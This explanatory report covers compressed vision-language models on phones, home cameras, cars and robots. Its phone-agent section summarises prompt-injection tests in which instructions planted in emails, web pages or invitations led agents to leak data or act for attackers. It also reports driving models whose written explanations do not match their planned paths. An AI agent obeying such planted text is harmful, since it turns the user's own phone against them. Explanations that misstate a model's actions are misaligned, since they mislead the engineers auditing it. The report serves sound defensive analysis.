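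Phones also slow down apps running in the background. Jayaraman's app normally took 8 to 13 seconds to read a line of a prescription, but 55 to 217 seconds with the screen locked. Speed also varies between phones. *Mobile AI Factory (2026)* reports a text model that ran 42 times slower on one phone than on another. A developer who tests on one fast phone may miss such delays.

### Why two phones can give different answers

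Chips round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Different chips split up long sums in different ways, and a tiny difference in the totals can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks.

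The same model file can give different answers on different machines, and repeating a test on one machine doesn't reveal this. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* compares a Mac with an embedded board running the same model files. For each model, the testers took 20 questions on which the two machines had disagreed and reran them three times on each machine. Each machine gave the same answer every time, so every disagreement recurred.

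Using 8-bit arithmetic does not guarantee identical outputs across devices, even though it uses whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *MLVC (2026)*, a video compression paper, reports that in a test of a very small 8-bit network on many devices, no two graphics chips or NPUs produced identical outputs. The likely reason is that chips use different precision and rounding rules when they convert numbers to 8 bits and back.

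Such differences leave most answers unchanged. Shekar and colleagues ran three small VLMs on a phone and on a server, asking about colors, shapes, counts and printed words in 40 simple drawings. The phone and server answers were either both right or both wrong for 40, 38 and 37 of the drawings, respectively. A worn label in bad light would probably produce more borderline answers.

Murthy and colleagues compared a model's descriptions of a picture of a cat on a bench when it ran on a phone's NPU and on its main processor. The NPU description mentioned the cat's eye color and posture, while the main processor's mentioned its fur. They consider the two equivalent, which is reasonable for this picture. But they tested only one picture, and if the model were describing a medicine bottle, the missing detail could be the dose.

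The runtime can matter more than the chip. In *Mobile AI Factory*, a small text model converted to 4-bit with one runtime's default settings scored 0.659 at recognizing what users want, while another 4-bit version of the same weights scored 0.767.

### Reading for someone who cannot see

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information (2026)* is a diary study in which blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o, a cloud model much too large to run on any phone. When they asked follow-up questions about text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained at least one invented detail. The errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong address or a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. There is no reason to expect a compressed model to make fewer of these errors.

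Jayaraman's experiment is the closest available test of a phone-sized model on medicines. It used 15 made-up prescriptions, six typed and nine handwritten. The 49 photographs of them showed 76 medicines in total. The first version of the app used ordinary software to read the text, then passed it to a text model with 270 million parameters. It found six of the 76 medicines and none of the handwritten ones.

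The second version uses a 4-bit build of Qwen2-VL-2B to reread the relevant lines from the image and pick out the medicines. It found all 31 typed medicines and 20 of the 45 handwritten ones, and invented none. It gave the wrong frequency or duration for three of the 51 it found. Each photograph took about a minute.

The larger model accounted for only part of the improvement. The first version cut out lines of text with upright rectangles, so it often read sloping handwriting as blank. Correcting this made 34 of the 45 handwritten names readable, though the old text model still extracted only two of them.

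One of the app's safeguards also caused errors. It replaced the model's numbers with any it found within 50 characters of the medicine's name, and sometimes that range reached into the next line. In one test, the safeguard changed atorvastatin from once a day to twice a day because it had picked up the instructions for metformin. It caused seven of the eight dosing errors in tests of the first version and its variants. Restricting it to the medicine's own line reduced the second version's errors from 12 to three.

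Another safeguard rejects photographs when the text-recognition software has low confidence. Of the 25 handwritten medicines that the second version missed, 21 were readable but on rejected photographs. Without this check, the app would have found 72 of the 76 medicines and still invented none, but it would have made six dosing errors instead of three. The check can also miss a garbled medicine name, because it averages confidence over the whole page and one bad name barely changes the score.

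Jayaraman would rather the app miss a medicine than suggest a wrong one, because the user still has the paper. This makes sense for a sighted user but not a blind one, who can't read the paper to check the app's suggestion. The results also probably overstate the app's performance, since one person wrote all the handwritten sheets and Jayaraman used the same photographs to improve and test the app.

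*From White Canes to Edge AI (2026)*, a survey of navigation aids, recommends that assistants report only what is visible, say when an image is too dark or blurred, and hand difficult tasks to a person. For medicine doses, handing the task to a person is the most important of these. The survey also cites a test in which a local system helped people reach for objects faster than a cloud VLM did and gave fewer wrong directions, so a narrow local tool can outperform a large general model at the task it was built for.

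### Agents that read the screen

A phone agent reads the screen, taps or types, and repeats this until the task is done. Gizchina's *Google’s new Gemini Intelligence is the Most Exclusive Feature of Android* reports that Google's agent can act in apps and on websites without further user input, and that Gemini Intelligence requires a phone with 12 GB of memory.

The agent's model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen as one sequence of tokens. An attacker can therefore write instructions into an email, web page or calendar invitation that the agent may obey. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MobileWorldSafety* with 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps. The user's request was always harmless, and the attacker controlled only content that could reach a phone in the normal way. After each run, software checked the phone's state, for example whether the agent had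 sent an email to the attacker's address. An AI judge decided unclear cases.

| Agent's model | Runs that reached the planted text | Agent followed it, fully or partly | Agent resisted and finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 130 | 87 (66.9%) | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 124 | 64 (51.6%) | 58 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 118 | 58 (49.2%) | 51 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 120 | 57 (47.5%) | 53 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 106 | 47 (44.3%) | 54 |
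| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 36 (40.4%) | 42 |

The smallest model looks safest partly because it failed to reach the planted text in 53 of the 142 tasks. A more capable version of the same agent would encounter more attacks. The smallest model is the only one of the six close to phone size, and it would still take 4.5 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. The experiment didn't compare compressed models with their originals, so the effect of quantization on these attacks remains unknown.

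Warning Qwen3.5-397B not to trust content on the screen reduced the attack success rate from 51.6% to 37.0%. But the number of tasks it completed safely rose only from 58 to 60, while the number in which it resisted the attack but didn't finish the task rose from 2 to 20. Users may turn the warning off if their agent often fails to finish tasks.

Many agents also read a text description of the screen that Android provides for accessibility tools. *Not an A11y (2026)* reports that adding a screenshot to one agent's input lowered the attack success rate from 89% to 62% when the agent ran Gemma 4 31B, but only from 58% to 51% with Qwen3.6 35B. Attacks still succeeded more than half the time with both models, so adding screenshots is not an adequate defense.

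In Meta's own test, planted instructions succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, compared with 25.6% for Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% for Qwen3.6 27B. Meta recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions. Ordinary app code should require this confirmation before any payment, deletion or message, because a model that follows an attacker's instructions may also follow one to skip the confirmation.

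### A home camera that watches for falls and fire

*UniCompress* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compressed Qwen3-VL-4B for home devices. The model's tasks include checking household camera images for falls, fire hazards, and dangerous behavior by children or pets, and choosing the next tap or other action on an Android phone. The table shows accuracy on 751 home-safety images and 2,062 phone-control steps.

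| Build | Weights | Home safety | Phone control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8.9 GB | 94.7% | 87.7% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 3.3 GB | 93.7% | 87.5% |
| 4 bits, UniCompress | 3.3 GB | 94.5% | 87.8% |
| 2 bits, GPTQ | 2.1 GB | 85.9% | 17.8% |
| 2 bits, UniCompress | 2.1 GB | 95.1% | 85.4% |

UniCompress starts from the GPTQ build and retrains it with the 16-bit model as teacher. Part of the training uses correct answers. In the rest, the compressed model generates its own answers and the teacher corrects them token by token, with extra weight on tokens where rounding changes the prediction most. This trains the model to recover from its own mistakes, which don't appear in the correct answers. Combining both kinds of training gave 95.1% on home safety, compared with 92.5% for correct answers alone and 93.7% for the model's own answers alone.

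The "2-bit" build leads the original by about three images, so the two are equally good on this test. Only part of the build is stored at 2 bits. The vision encoder is at 4 bits and some parts stay at 16, so the file averages about 3.8 bits per weight.

In phone control, small losses in per-step accuracy add up over a task. If errors are independent, the original model would get five consecutive steps right 52% of the time (0.877⁵), and the retrained 2-bit build 45% of the time.

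The home-safety scores look good enough for a product, but Liu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and overall accuracy is a poor guide when the event is rare. Suppose a camera checks one image a minute, or 43,200 in a 30-day month. A person falls once that month and lies on the floor for five minutes, so five images show a fall. Suppose the model recognizes 95% of images with a fall and correctly ignores 95% of those without one. Then it produces

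real alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

false alarms: 43,195 × 0.05 ≈ 2,160

Only about 0.2% of the alarms are real. The household gets 72 false alarms a day and will probably turn the camera off before anyone falls. In general,

share of alarms that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of images that show the event, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the model could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless image in 9,000.

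A test with 751 images can't establish such a low rate. Even if all 751 were harmless and the model raised no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%, or about 170 false alarms a month.

Requiring three alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because errors in neighboring images usually have the same cause. A coat on the floor that looks like a person at 9 p.m. will still look like one at 9:02. If errors were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.05³, which would give about five a month, and the camera would still catch 94% of five-minute falls. Waiting for three images also delays the alarm by two minutes, which may be acceptable for a fall but is risky for a fire.

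### How private is a local model in practice?

Local processing lets the original image stay on the device, which helps protect privacy when a camera is in a bedroom or someone photographs a prescription. But other parts of the product may still send data elsewhere. A fall alarm, for example, has to alert somebody outside the home, and the developer decides whether the alert includes a picture.

Some requests also go to larger models. Apple's most capable server model, which handles agent tasks, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers. Apple says it applies the same privacy protections there as on its own servers. Users still have to trust that design, and agent tasks may involve the most private content on the phone.

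A local agent can also send out private data. In tests by Chen and colleagues, attacks that made agents disclose sensitive information were among those that succeeded most consistently. Running the model on the phone doesn't prevent the agent from emailing someone's address to a stranger. Meta also tested whether models share personal information in situations where it isn't appropriate. Muse Glimmer had a violation score of 26.4, compared with 12.1 for Gemma 4 31B and 53.4 for Qwen3.6 27B (lower is better).

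When a model runs on the user's device, its maker can't see the errors it makes. In Jayaraman's test, about one in 17 of the medicines found had a wrong schedule. The maker of a private app has to rely on complaints to notice such a pattern, and a blind user who never learns that a dose was wrong won't complain. Moving the model to servers like Apple's wouldn't solve this, because Apple designed them so that it can't see the requests either.

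Makers can test a model on phones without collecting anyone's photographs. Shekar and colleagues built a system that sends test questions to phones, which return their answers, speed and battery temperature. They repeated a test of 40 drawings five days later on a newer version of the app and got the same answers. Such a test can catch a bad update, but it can't show how the model handles the blurred labels and cluttered rooms that users photograph.

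## What can go wrong in vehicles?

A car maker can use a vision-language model in three ways. A cabin assistant answers questions from the people in the car. A scene interpreter watches the road and advises the software that plans the car's path. A VLA plans the path itself.

Suppose the model fails to recognize a flooded road ahead. A cabin assistant gives the driver a wrong answer, but the driver can still see the water. A scene interpreter gives the planning software no warning, so the car may continue at full speed. A VLA steers into the water unless another system stops it.

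A cabin assistant can also interfere with the driving software, even when its answers are correct. If the two share a computer, a long conversation takes up memory and bandwidth that the driving software may need. The car maker has to reserve enough of both for driving or put the assistant on a separate computer.

### What runs on the car's computer

It is hard to tell from public information which of these models are on the road. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet from August 2026, lists General Motors, Toyota, Mercedes-Benz, BYD, Li Auto and XPENG among the partners for its DRIVE car computers, but doesn't show what software they run. It names Lucid, JLR and Uber as companies interested in Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of open driving VLAs, but says their interest doesn't confirm that any car on sale uses the model.

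NVIDIA intends the published Alpamayo models to be used as teachers in data centers, not to run in cars. A developer distills one into a smaller student model, quantizes the student and installs it on DRIVE AGX Thor, a car computer with 64 GB of memory. The model that anyone can download and test is therefore not the one that drives the car.

| Model | Parameters | Average path error | AlpaSim score |
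|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 |

NVIDIA measures the path error by having the model predict six paths for the next 6.4 seconds of a recorded drive, then averaging the distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. This makes the model look more accurate than it would be when driving, because a car can follow only one path and there is no way to tell in advance which of the six is best. The AlpaSim score comes from a simulator in which the model controls the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first model, defines the score as the average number of kilometers between events in which the car leaves the road or comes too close to another road user.

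A score of 1.50 would be terrible for a car on the road, but these scenes are deliberately difficult and the car has no other safety system.

The table is fairly good news for anyone who needs a smaller model. Going from 10 to 34 billion parameters reduced the path error by half a centimeter, and the improvement in the AlpaSim score is within the margin of error. The path error fell by 30 centimeters between Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which are the same size. NVIDIA added reinforcement learning to the training of version 1.5, so better training may have reduced the error more than extra parameters did. Size still mattered among smaller models in *Alpamayo-R1*, where a version with seven billion parameters had an 11% lower path error than one with half a billion trained on the same data.

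Memory is less of a problem in cars than on phones. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 used 31.6 GB at 16 bits when it generated six paths, which would leave half of Thor's memory free. But Alpamayo 2 Super needs about 76 GB at its peak with seven cameras, more than Thor has.

When a model doesn't fit in a graphics card's memory, developers can keep part of it in the computer's main memory and copy each layer over just before the card uses it. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes this as an alternative to compression, which it says always reduces accuracy. The method doesn't help on a computer with unified memory, because there is no separate main memory to copy from.

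### How Alpamayo plans a path

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the released model runs, based on a study of its code. The model receives four recent images from each of four cameras and the car's positions over the past 1.6 seconds. The language model writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, for example that it should move right to avoid construction barriers. The action expert then refines a random sequence of movements in ten passes, using both the scene and the explanation.

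The result is 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which says how sharply the car turns. Software converts them into a path step by step:

new speed = old speed + acceleration × 0.1 s

new heading = old heading + curvature × distance traveled in the step

A car traveling at 70 km/h (19.4 m/s) with an acceleration of −4 m/s² slows to 19.0 m/s after one step and 15.4 m/s after ten. At a curvature of 0.01 per meter, the car follows a circle with a 100-meter radius.

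The model outputs accelerations and curvatures instead of positions, so its paths are smooth and don't jump sideways. A smooth path can still be unsafe, for example if it leads into a parked truck.

### How far does the car travel while the model computes?

*Alpamayo-R1* reports that the model takes 99 milliseconds to produce a path, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 1.9 meters. NVIDIA measured this on an RTX 6000 Pro, which is a workstation graphics card, not a car computer. The released models were much slower in later measurements.

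| Model | Computer | Time for one path | Distance at 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, without explanation | RTX 6000 Pro | 0.029 s | 0.6 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | RTX 6000 Pro | 0.099 s | 1.9 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.717 s | 14 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.151 s | 2.9 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Jetson Thor | 3.77 s | 73 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | Jetson Thor | 0.944 s | 18 m |
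| Alpamayo 1 | DGX Spark | about 4 s | 78 m |

The table mixes different setups. *Alpamayo-R1* describes experiments with two front cameras and five refinement passes, while Li and colleagues ran the ten-billion-parameter successor with four cameras and eight passes. Even so, a developer who downloads the released model expecting the paper's 99 milliseconds will find it slower.

During these delays, the car follows the previous path, which covers 6.4 seconds. If a child runs into the road right after the cameras have taken their images, the model has to finish computing a path from those images before it can compute one that accounts for the child. The delay can be almost twice the time in the table. On Jetson Thor with FlashDrive, the car could travel for up to 1.9 seconds, or 37 meters, before it begins to brake.

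Writing the explanation takes up much of this time. In *Alpamayo-R1*, it takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 1.4 meters. The explanations reduced the half-billion-parameter version's path error in difficult scenes to 0.87 meters, from 0.99 for a version trained only to output paths. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the model with explanations left the road in 11%, compared with 17% without them, and had close encounters in 3%, compared with 4%, a difference of about one scene. NVIDIA's fact sheet reports a 35% reduction in close encounters, but in the paper that figure refers to leaving the road.

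The explanation is harder to justify on slower hardware. Jeon and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1 on DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, where it generated about ten tokens per second. Its explanations were 11 to 20 tokens long, so each took between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds to generate, during which the vehicle would travel 21 to 38 meters.

A safety engineer also has to plan for the longest possible explanation. The software's default limit is 256 tokens, which would take 25 seconds to generate, and the car would travel nearly half a kilometer in that time. Jeon and colleagues never saw an explanation longer than 20 tokens and kept the default because a lower limit might harm the model's reasoning. In a car, the software would need a firm time limit and a safe fallback for when the model exceeds it.

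### How FlashDrive makes the model faster

Li and colleagues' FlashDrive cuts the time on the workstation card from 717 to 151 milliseconds through four changes. Three of the four images from each camera were already in the model's input at the previous step, so FlashDrive processes only the new image and reuses the KV cache for the other three. A small draft model proposes several words of the explanation at once, and the large model checks them. The action expert skips four of its eight refinement passes, because the path changes little in the middle passes. FlashDrive also uses more efficient low-level code.

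They then quantized the language model to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. This saved another 25 milliseconds, a small part of the total, and reduced memory use from 31.6 to 18.3 GB. They left the action expert at 16 bits because they consider its outputs the most sensitive to rounding.

Reusing the cache, which is also a kind of compression, did more damage than rounding. It raised the error of a single predicted path from 1.72 to 2.04 meters. Li and colleagues brought the error back down to 1.73 meters by retraining the action expert, but when they retrained the language model instead, it rose to 4.69 meters. As with SPEED-Q, tests of the original model therefore don't cover the faster one.

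### Does compression make the driving worse?

Quantization barely changed the average path error of Alpamayo 1.5. When Li and colleagues quantized their accelerated version of the model, the error of a single path rose from 1.563 to 1.573 meters, while the error of the best of six paths fell from 0.850 to 0.844 meters.

Together, the changes raised the average best-of-six error from 0.767 to 0.844 meters. That could mean every path got about 8 centimeters worse, or that one path in 100 got about 8 meters worse and the others didn't change. Li and colleagues call the increase negligible compared with the width of a lane, which would be right in the first case but not the second.

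Recorded drives can also hide errors because the model's decisions don't affect what happens next. In NVIDIA's example, a car changes lanes while the car beside it continues along its recorded path.

Li and colleagues therefore also ran a closed-loop test on 100 simulated scenes. The accelerated model had a lower collision rate than the original (15% against 19%) and left the road less often (32% against 41%), but it was in the wrong lane more often (51% against 45%). With only 100 scenes, chance could explain all of these differences, so the test gives no good evidence that the accelerated model is safer or more dangerous. The test also compares all the changes at once, so it can't isolate the effect of quantization. Both versions crashed or left the road far too often to drive without other safeguards.

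Even a closed-loop simulation leaves out some of what happens on a road. In the *Alpamayo-R1* simulations, other cars and pedestrians followed their recorded paths and didn't react to the model's car. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car had strayed more than four meters from the recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable there, so the results may leave out some of the worst driving.

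Quantization did much more damage in a test of a scene interpreter. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a VLM that runs beside the driving system, looks for unusual hazards and triggers a safe fallback when it finds one. The model is Cosmos-Reason1-7B, from the same NVIDIA family as the language model in *Alpamayo-R1*. Quantized to 4 bits with NF4, it answered in 0.80 seconds, and 82.8% of its alerts were correct. A car at 70 km/h travels 16 meters in that time, but the delay may be acceptable for a system that only gives early warnings.

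On video, however, the 4-bit build found only 10.6% of the hazards, while the 16-bit and 8-bit builds found about 77%. A developer who compared the builds only on speed and the share of alerts that were correct would have chosen the 4-bit build.

The builds that found more hazards also raised many false alarms. The paper gives their F1 score, which combines recall (the share of hazards found) with precision (the share of alerts that are correct):

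F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 of 50.8% and a recall of 77% imply a precision of about 38%. For every 100 hazards, such a system would give 77 correct alerts and about 126 false ones. If the car slowed down or pulled over at each alert, it would create new dangers for the cars behind.

These results may be consistent with those of Li and colleagues. NF4 rounds weights differently from their method, and a hazard detector has to choose between "hazard" and "no hazard". A small shift in the model's scores can change many of those decisions, while the same shift might move a planned path by only a few centimeters. A 4-bit model that plans paths well may therefore still be poor at spotting hazards.

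Few tests seem to isolate the effect of compression on driving models. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tests three VLMs on 500 images of road hazards in Bangladesh, but it runs one at 4 bits, one at 8 and one at 16 because of limited graphics memory. Any difference in their results could come from the model, the precision or the way each one processes images.

### Testing the build that will drive

NVIDIA's published example of quantizing Alpamayo 1 keeps the vision encoder at high precision and uses calibration data from 16 driving clips to choose the other settings. The clips in NVIDIA's public dataset last 20 seconds each, so this is at most about five minutes of driving, which can hardly include rain, snow, tunnels, night driving and roadworks in every country where a company sells cars.

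By default, the example produces a simulated quantized model, which rounds the weights but still stores them at 16 bits. This is convenient for measuring accuracy, but the build for a car would use packed 4-bit or 8-bit numbers and different low-level code, so its results could differ slightly. When a reviewer asked whether any software could run the quantized versions, the contributor knew only of evaluation scripts, but said they had checked the accuracy of those versions.

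The release described in *Alpamayo-R1-10B (Vision-Language-Action)*, NVIDIA's guide to running the model on Thor, supports only a 16-bit version. This restriction may not last, since NVIDIA says its runtime for car computers supports 4-bit language models in general. But with such a restriction, a team could end up measuring accuracy on one build and speed on another.

The final test has to take place in a car. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes trials of ReCogDrive, another driving VLA, on a full-size vehicle. A hazard emerged in each trial, and a safety driver braked if a collision seemed likely. The original model completed one of five trials without the driver's help. A version retrained on recorded data completed four, and a version that received closed-loop training completed two.

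The version trained in closed loop, where a model learns from the consequences of its actions, did worse than the other, though five trials per version are too few for firm conclusions. The paper suggests that this training put too much emphasis on the first point of the planned path. These models were not compressed, but a distilled student also goes through new training and could change in similarly unexpected ways.

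### When the explanation doesn't match the path

NVIDIA presents written explanations as a way to inspect and audit driving decisions, and they can help an engineer diagnose a failure. If a car hits a traffic cone and the explanation doesn't mention cones, the model probably didn't detect the cone. If the explanation mentions the need to avoid the cone, the problem is more likely in the planned path.

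However, an explanation can be wrong or have little to do with what the car does. *Alpamayo-R1* shows an early version of its model overlooking construction barriers and describing an ordinary drive behind a red car. It warns that such a model can also invent causes that aren't in the scene. In another example, the explanation correctly described stopping at a stop sign and then continuing, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed.

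NVIDIA measured these mismatches with software that converts the planned path into basic actions, such as braking or turning left, and checks whether the explanation describes the same actions. They matched in 62% of cases. After NVIDIA trained the model to write better explanations, a larger AI model's average rating of them rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the path fell to 53%.

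Adding a reward for consistency raised the match to 85%. With a further reward for safe driving, the match was 83%, and close encounters fell from 6.9% in the original model to 3.7%. The final version's explanation still failed the check in about one case in six. Some of these failures may be harmless, because the check also fails any explanation that the software can't interpret.

Quantization could weaken the link between text and path again, particularly when developers round the language model to 4 bits but leave the action expert at 16. Developers could detect this with little effort by running the same rule on both builds.

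Text in the street may also cause errors. A VLM that can read temporary road signs can also read misleading ones, and the phone agents described earlier often followed instructions that an attacker had placed on the screen. Developers therefore need to test driving models with false signs and repeat the tests after compression.

### Can a conventional system catch the errors?

Many engineers would reply that the VLM doesn't have to be reliable by itself, because a simpler system can check its plan and brake when the plan is dangerous. Jeon and colleagues argue something similar. They consider a four-second delay impractical for real-time driving, but note that developers often pair slow VLAs with lightweight driving models for safety.

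Such a check could measure the distance to the nearest obstacle with radar and reject any path that doesn't leave enough room to stop:

distance needed = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 70 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs about 33 meters to stop: 1.9 before braking begins and 31.5 while braking. If it had to wait 0.94 seconds for a new path from the VLA, it would need 50 meters. A separate check can therefore prevent collisions that even a perfect VLA would be too slow to avoid. Compressing the model also doesn't change how the check works.

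This is a strong argument for limiting collisions with things that sensors can measure, but a weaker one for limiting errors of interpretation. Radar can't detect that a police officer is waving the car onto the other side of the road, or that a closed lane will end behind the next bend. Car makers want VLMs precisely for such situations, and the conventional check is least useful there. The check also has to be independent of the VLM, because if both use the same camera, low sun can make both fail at once.

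Another option is to give the VLM less authority. Alpamayo 2 Super can output a decision such as "yield" or "change lanes" and leave the path to a conventional planner, which can reject the decision. NVIDIA compared these decisions with labeled ones on 94,000 clips and measured their intersection over union, which was 74.6% for sideways movements and 61.9% for speed decisions such as stopping and accelerating. A planner can reject an unsafe "accelerate" if it detects an obstacle, but a missing "stop" is harder to catch when only the VLM could understand the reason for stopping.

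The simulations of Alpamayo don't compare the same drives with and without an independent check, so they can't show how many collisions such a check would prevent. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* warns against deploying its own system as the only safety layer.

### Where a compressed model fits badly into safety standards

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers faults such as a broken sensor, a software bug or a flipped bit in memory. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The ratings range from ASIL A to ASIL D, which has the strictest requirements.

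A VLM can miss a pedestrian even when every part of the computer works as designed. Quantization complicates this problem because it introduces rounding errors deliberately, and nobody can say which of billions of slightly altered weights caused the mistake. NVIDIA says its car operating system has ASIL D certification. This helps ensure that the model's calculations run correctly and without interference from other programs, but it doesn't show that the model makes good decisions.

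*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* sets an "ASIL-D" target of finding at least 90% of hazards, so a system could meet it and still miss one hazard in ten. The figure is the paper's own interpretation, because ISO 26262 contains no such figure for neural networks.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, which suits VLMs better. It requires developers to look for conditions in which a correctly working system becomes dangerous, such as glare or an unusual vehicle, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. These conditions may differ between builds. Hundreds of answers can change while average accuracy hardly moves, as the comparisons of 16-bit and 4-bit models showed. A list of dangerous conditions for the teacher is a useful starting point for testing its student, but developers still need to search again.

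ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how developers choose training data and build an argument that the system is safe. For a compressed model, that argument has to cover the teacher, the distillation data, the calibration data and the final build. NVIDIA says Alpamayo's explanations support work under this standard. The explanations can be used as supporting evidence, but they can't prove why the car acted as it did because of the mismatches between text and path.

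### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), manufacturers must maintain audited safety processes throughout the vehicle's life, run credible tests and present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor vehicles in use, report on their performance and install a system that stores driving data.

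As of early December 2026, these rules don't yet govern cars on the road. They take effect in January 2027, according to an AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The law firm Sidley explained before the vote, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that each participating country would then have to implement the global technical regulation through its own process. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is already preparing mandatory standards that build on the regulation. They will cover Level 3 systems, in which a person must take over when asked, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within the conditions they are designed for.

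Siddartha Khastgir points out in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that the rules are technology neutral. A manufacturer may use a VLM if it meets the same performance requirements as any other system. This is sensible, since a limit on bits per weight would soon be out of date and would be a poor measure of safety. But it leaves the manufacturer to show that evidence from a 16-bit teacher in a data center applies to a 4-bit student in a car.

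The requirement to store data will be harder to meet for a VLA than it sounds. Alpamayo's action expert starts from random numbers, so the same images can lead to different paths. To reproduce a decision after a crash, investigators would need the images, the exact build, its runtime settings and those random numbers.

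## What can go wrong in robots?

Unlike a car, a robot arm has to touch things to do its job, so the software that keeps it safe must distinguish the cup it is supposed to grasp from the vase next to it and from a person's hand. Compression can make the arm's movements less accurate, and a slow on-board computer can make them late. Most published tests record only whether the arm finished its task, so they would count a run as a success even if the arm knocked over the vase on its way to the cup.

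### From camera image to movement

Like most current VLAs, the small open model SmolVLA outputs a chunk of actions at a time. *E-VLA* (2026), which builds on a version of SmolVLA with about half a billion parameters, explains that the software queues these actions and the robot carries them out one after another.

The simplest way to refill the queue is to let it run empty, then take a new image and run the model, but the arm pauses between chunks while it waits. Alternatively, the model can compute the next chunk while the arm is still moving. In *SmolVLA* (2025), a real robot using this second method moved 19 cubes into a box in a fixed time, compared with 9 when it waited. The two methods had similar success rates on three tasks.

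To avoid pauses, each chunk must last at least as long as it takes to compute the next one:

actions carried out per chunk ≥ actions per second × computing time

*AdaVLA* (2026) reports that SmolVLA took 803 milliseconds per chunk of actions on a Jetson AGX Orin. An arm carrying out 30 actions per second would use up 24 actions in that time. AdaVLA's method runs the full number of refinement passes only in the critical parts of a task, and it cut the time to 497 milliseconds, or 15 actions. The arm put a banana in a basket in 29 of 30 trials with the method and 25 of 30 without it, so there is no sign that using fewer passes did harm.

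Longer chunks don't help the arm react sooner. As with the car, up to two computing times can pass before the arm responds to something new, even if the model is always computing the next chunk. At 803 milliseconds each, that is 1.6 seconds, in which a hand reaching into the workspace at 1 meter per second travels 1.6 meters. An arm that waits for its queue to empty must also finish the current chunk first, which adds 0.8 seconds if the chunk has 25 actions.

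Published speeds can obscure this delay. *BitVLA* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a speed of 341 Hz because its model outputs 25 actions every 73 milliseconds, but the model can process a new image only about 14 times a second.

### What happens when actions are out of date

By the time a new chunk of actions is ready, the arm has moved from its position in the image. *VLASH* (2025) reports that switching directly to the new chunk makes control unstable. Its method changes the model's input to account for the state the robot will be in when the new actions begin.

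This works less well as the delay grows. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) tested VLASH on a real arm that had to put a toy bear into a box. In half of the trials, the target moved by up to 10 centimeters while the arm was reaching. With no added delay, VLASH succeeded in 100% of trials with a still target and 90% with a moving one. With 0.4 seconds of added delay, those rates fell to 60% and 30%, and with one second it failed every time.

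The paper's own system keeps the vision encoder and action head close to the robot and runs only the large language model remotely. It still succeeded in 80% and 70% of trials with one second of added delay. Each condition had only ten trials, but the drop from nearly perfect to zero is too large to be chance.

A wrong value in a settings file can cause similar trouble without any delay. In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the same model succeeded less often when the robot carried out 50 actions before looking again, instead of the intended 10.

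Developers also need to decide what the robot does when no new actions arrive. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which many factory robots share a pool of servers. Users choose in advance what a robot does if the servers respond late, such as stopping, returning to a safe position or calling a person. Emergency stopping runs on the robot itself. A robot that runs its model on its own computer also needs such a plan, since the model can crash or slow down.

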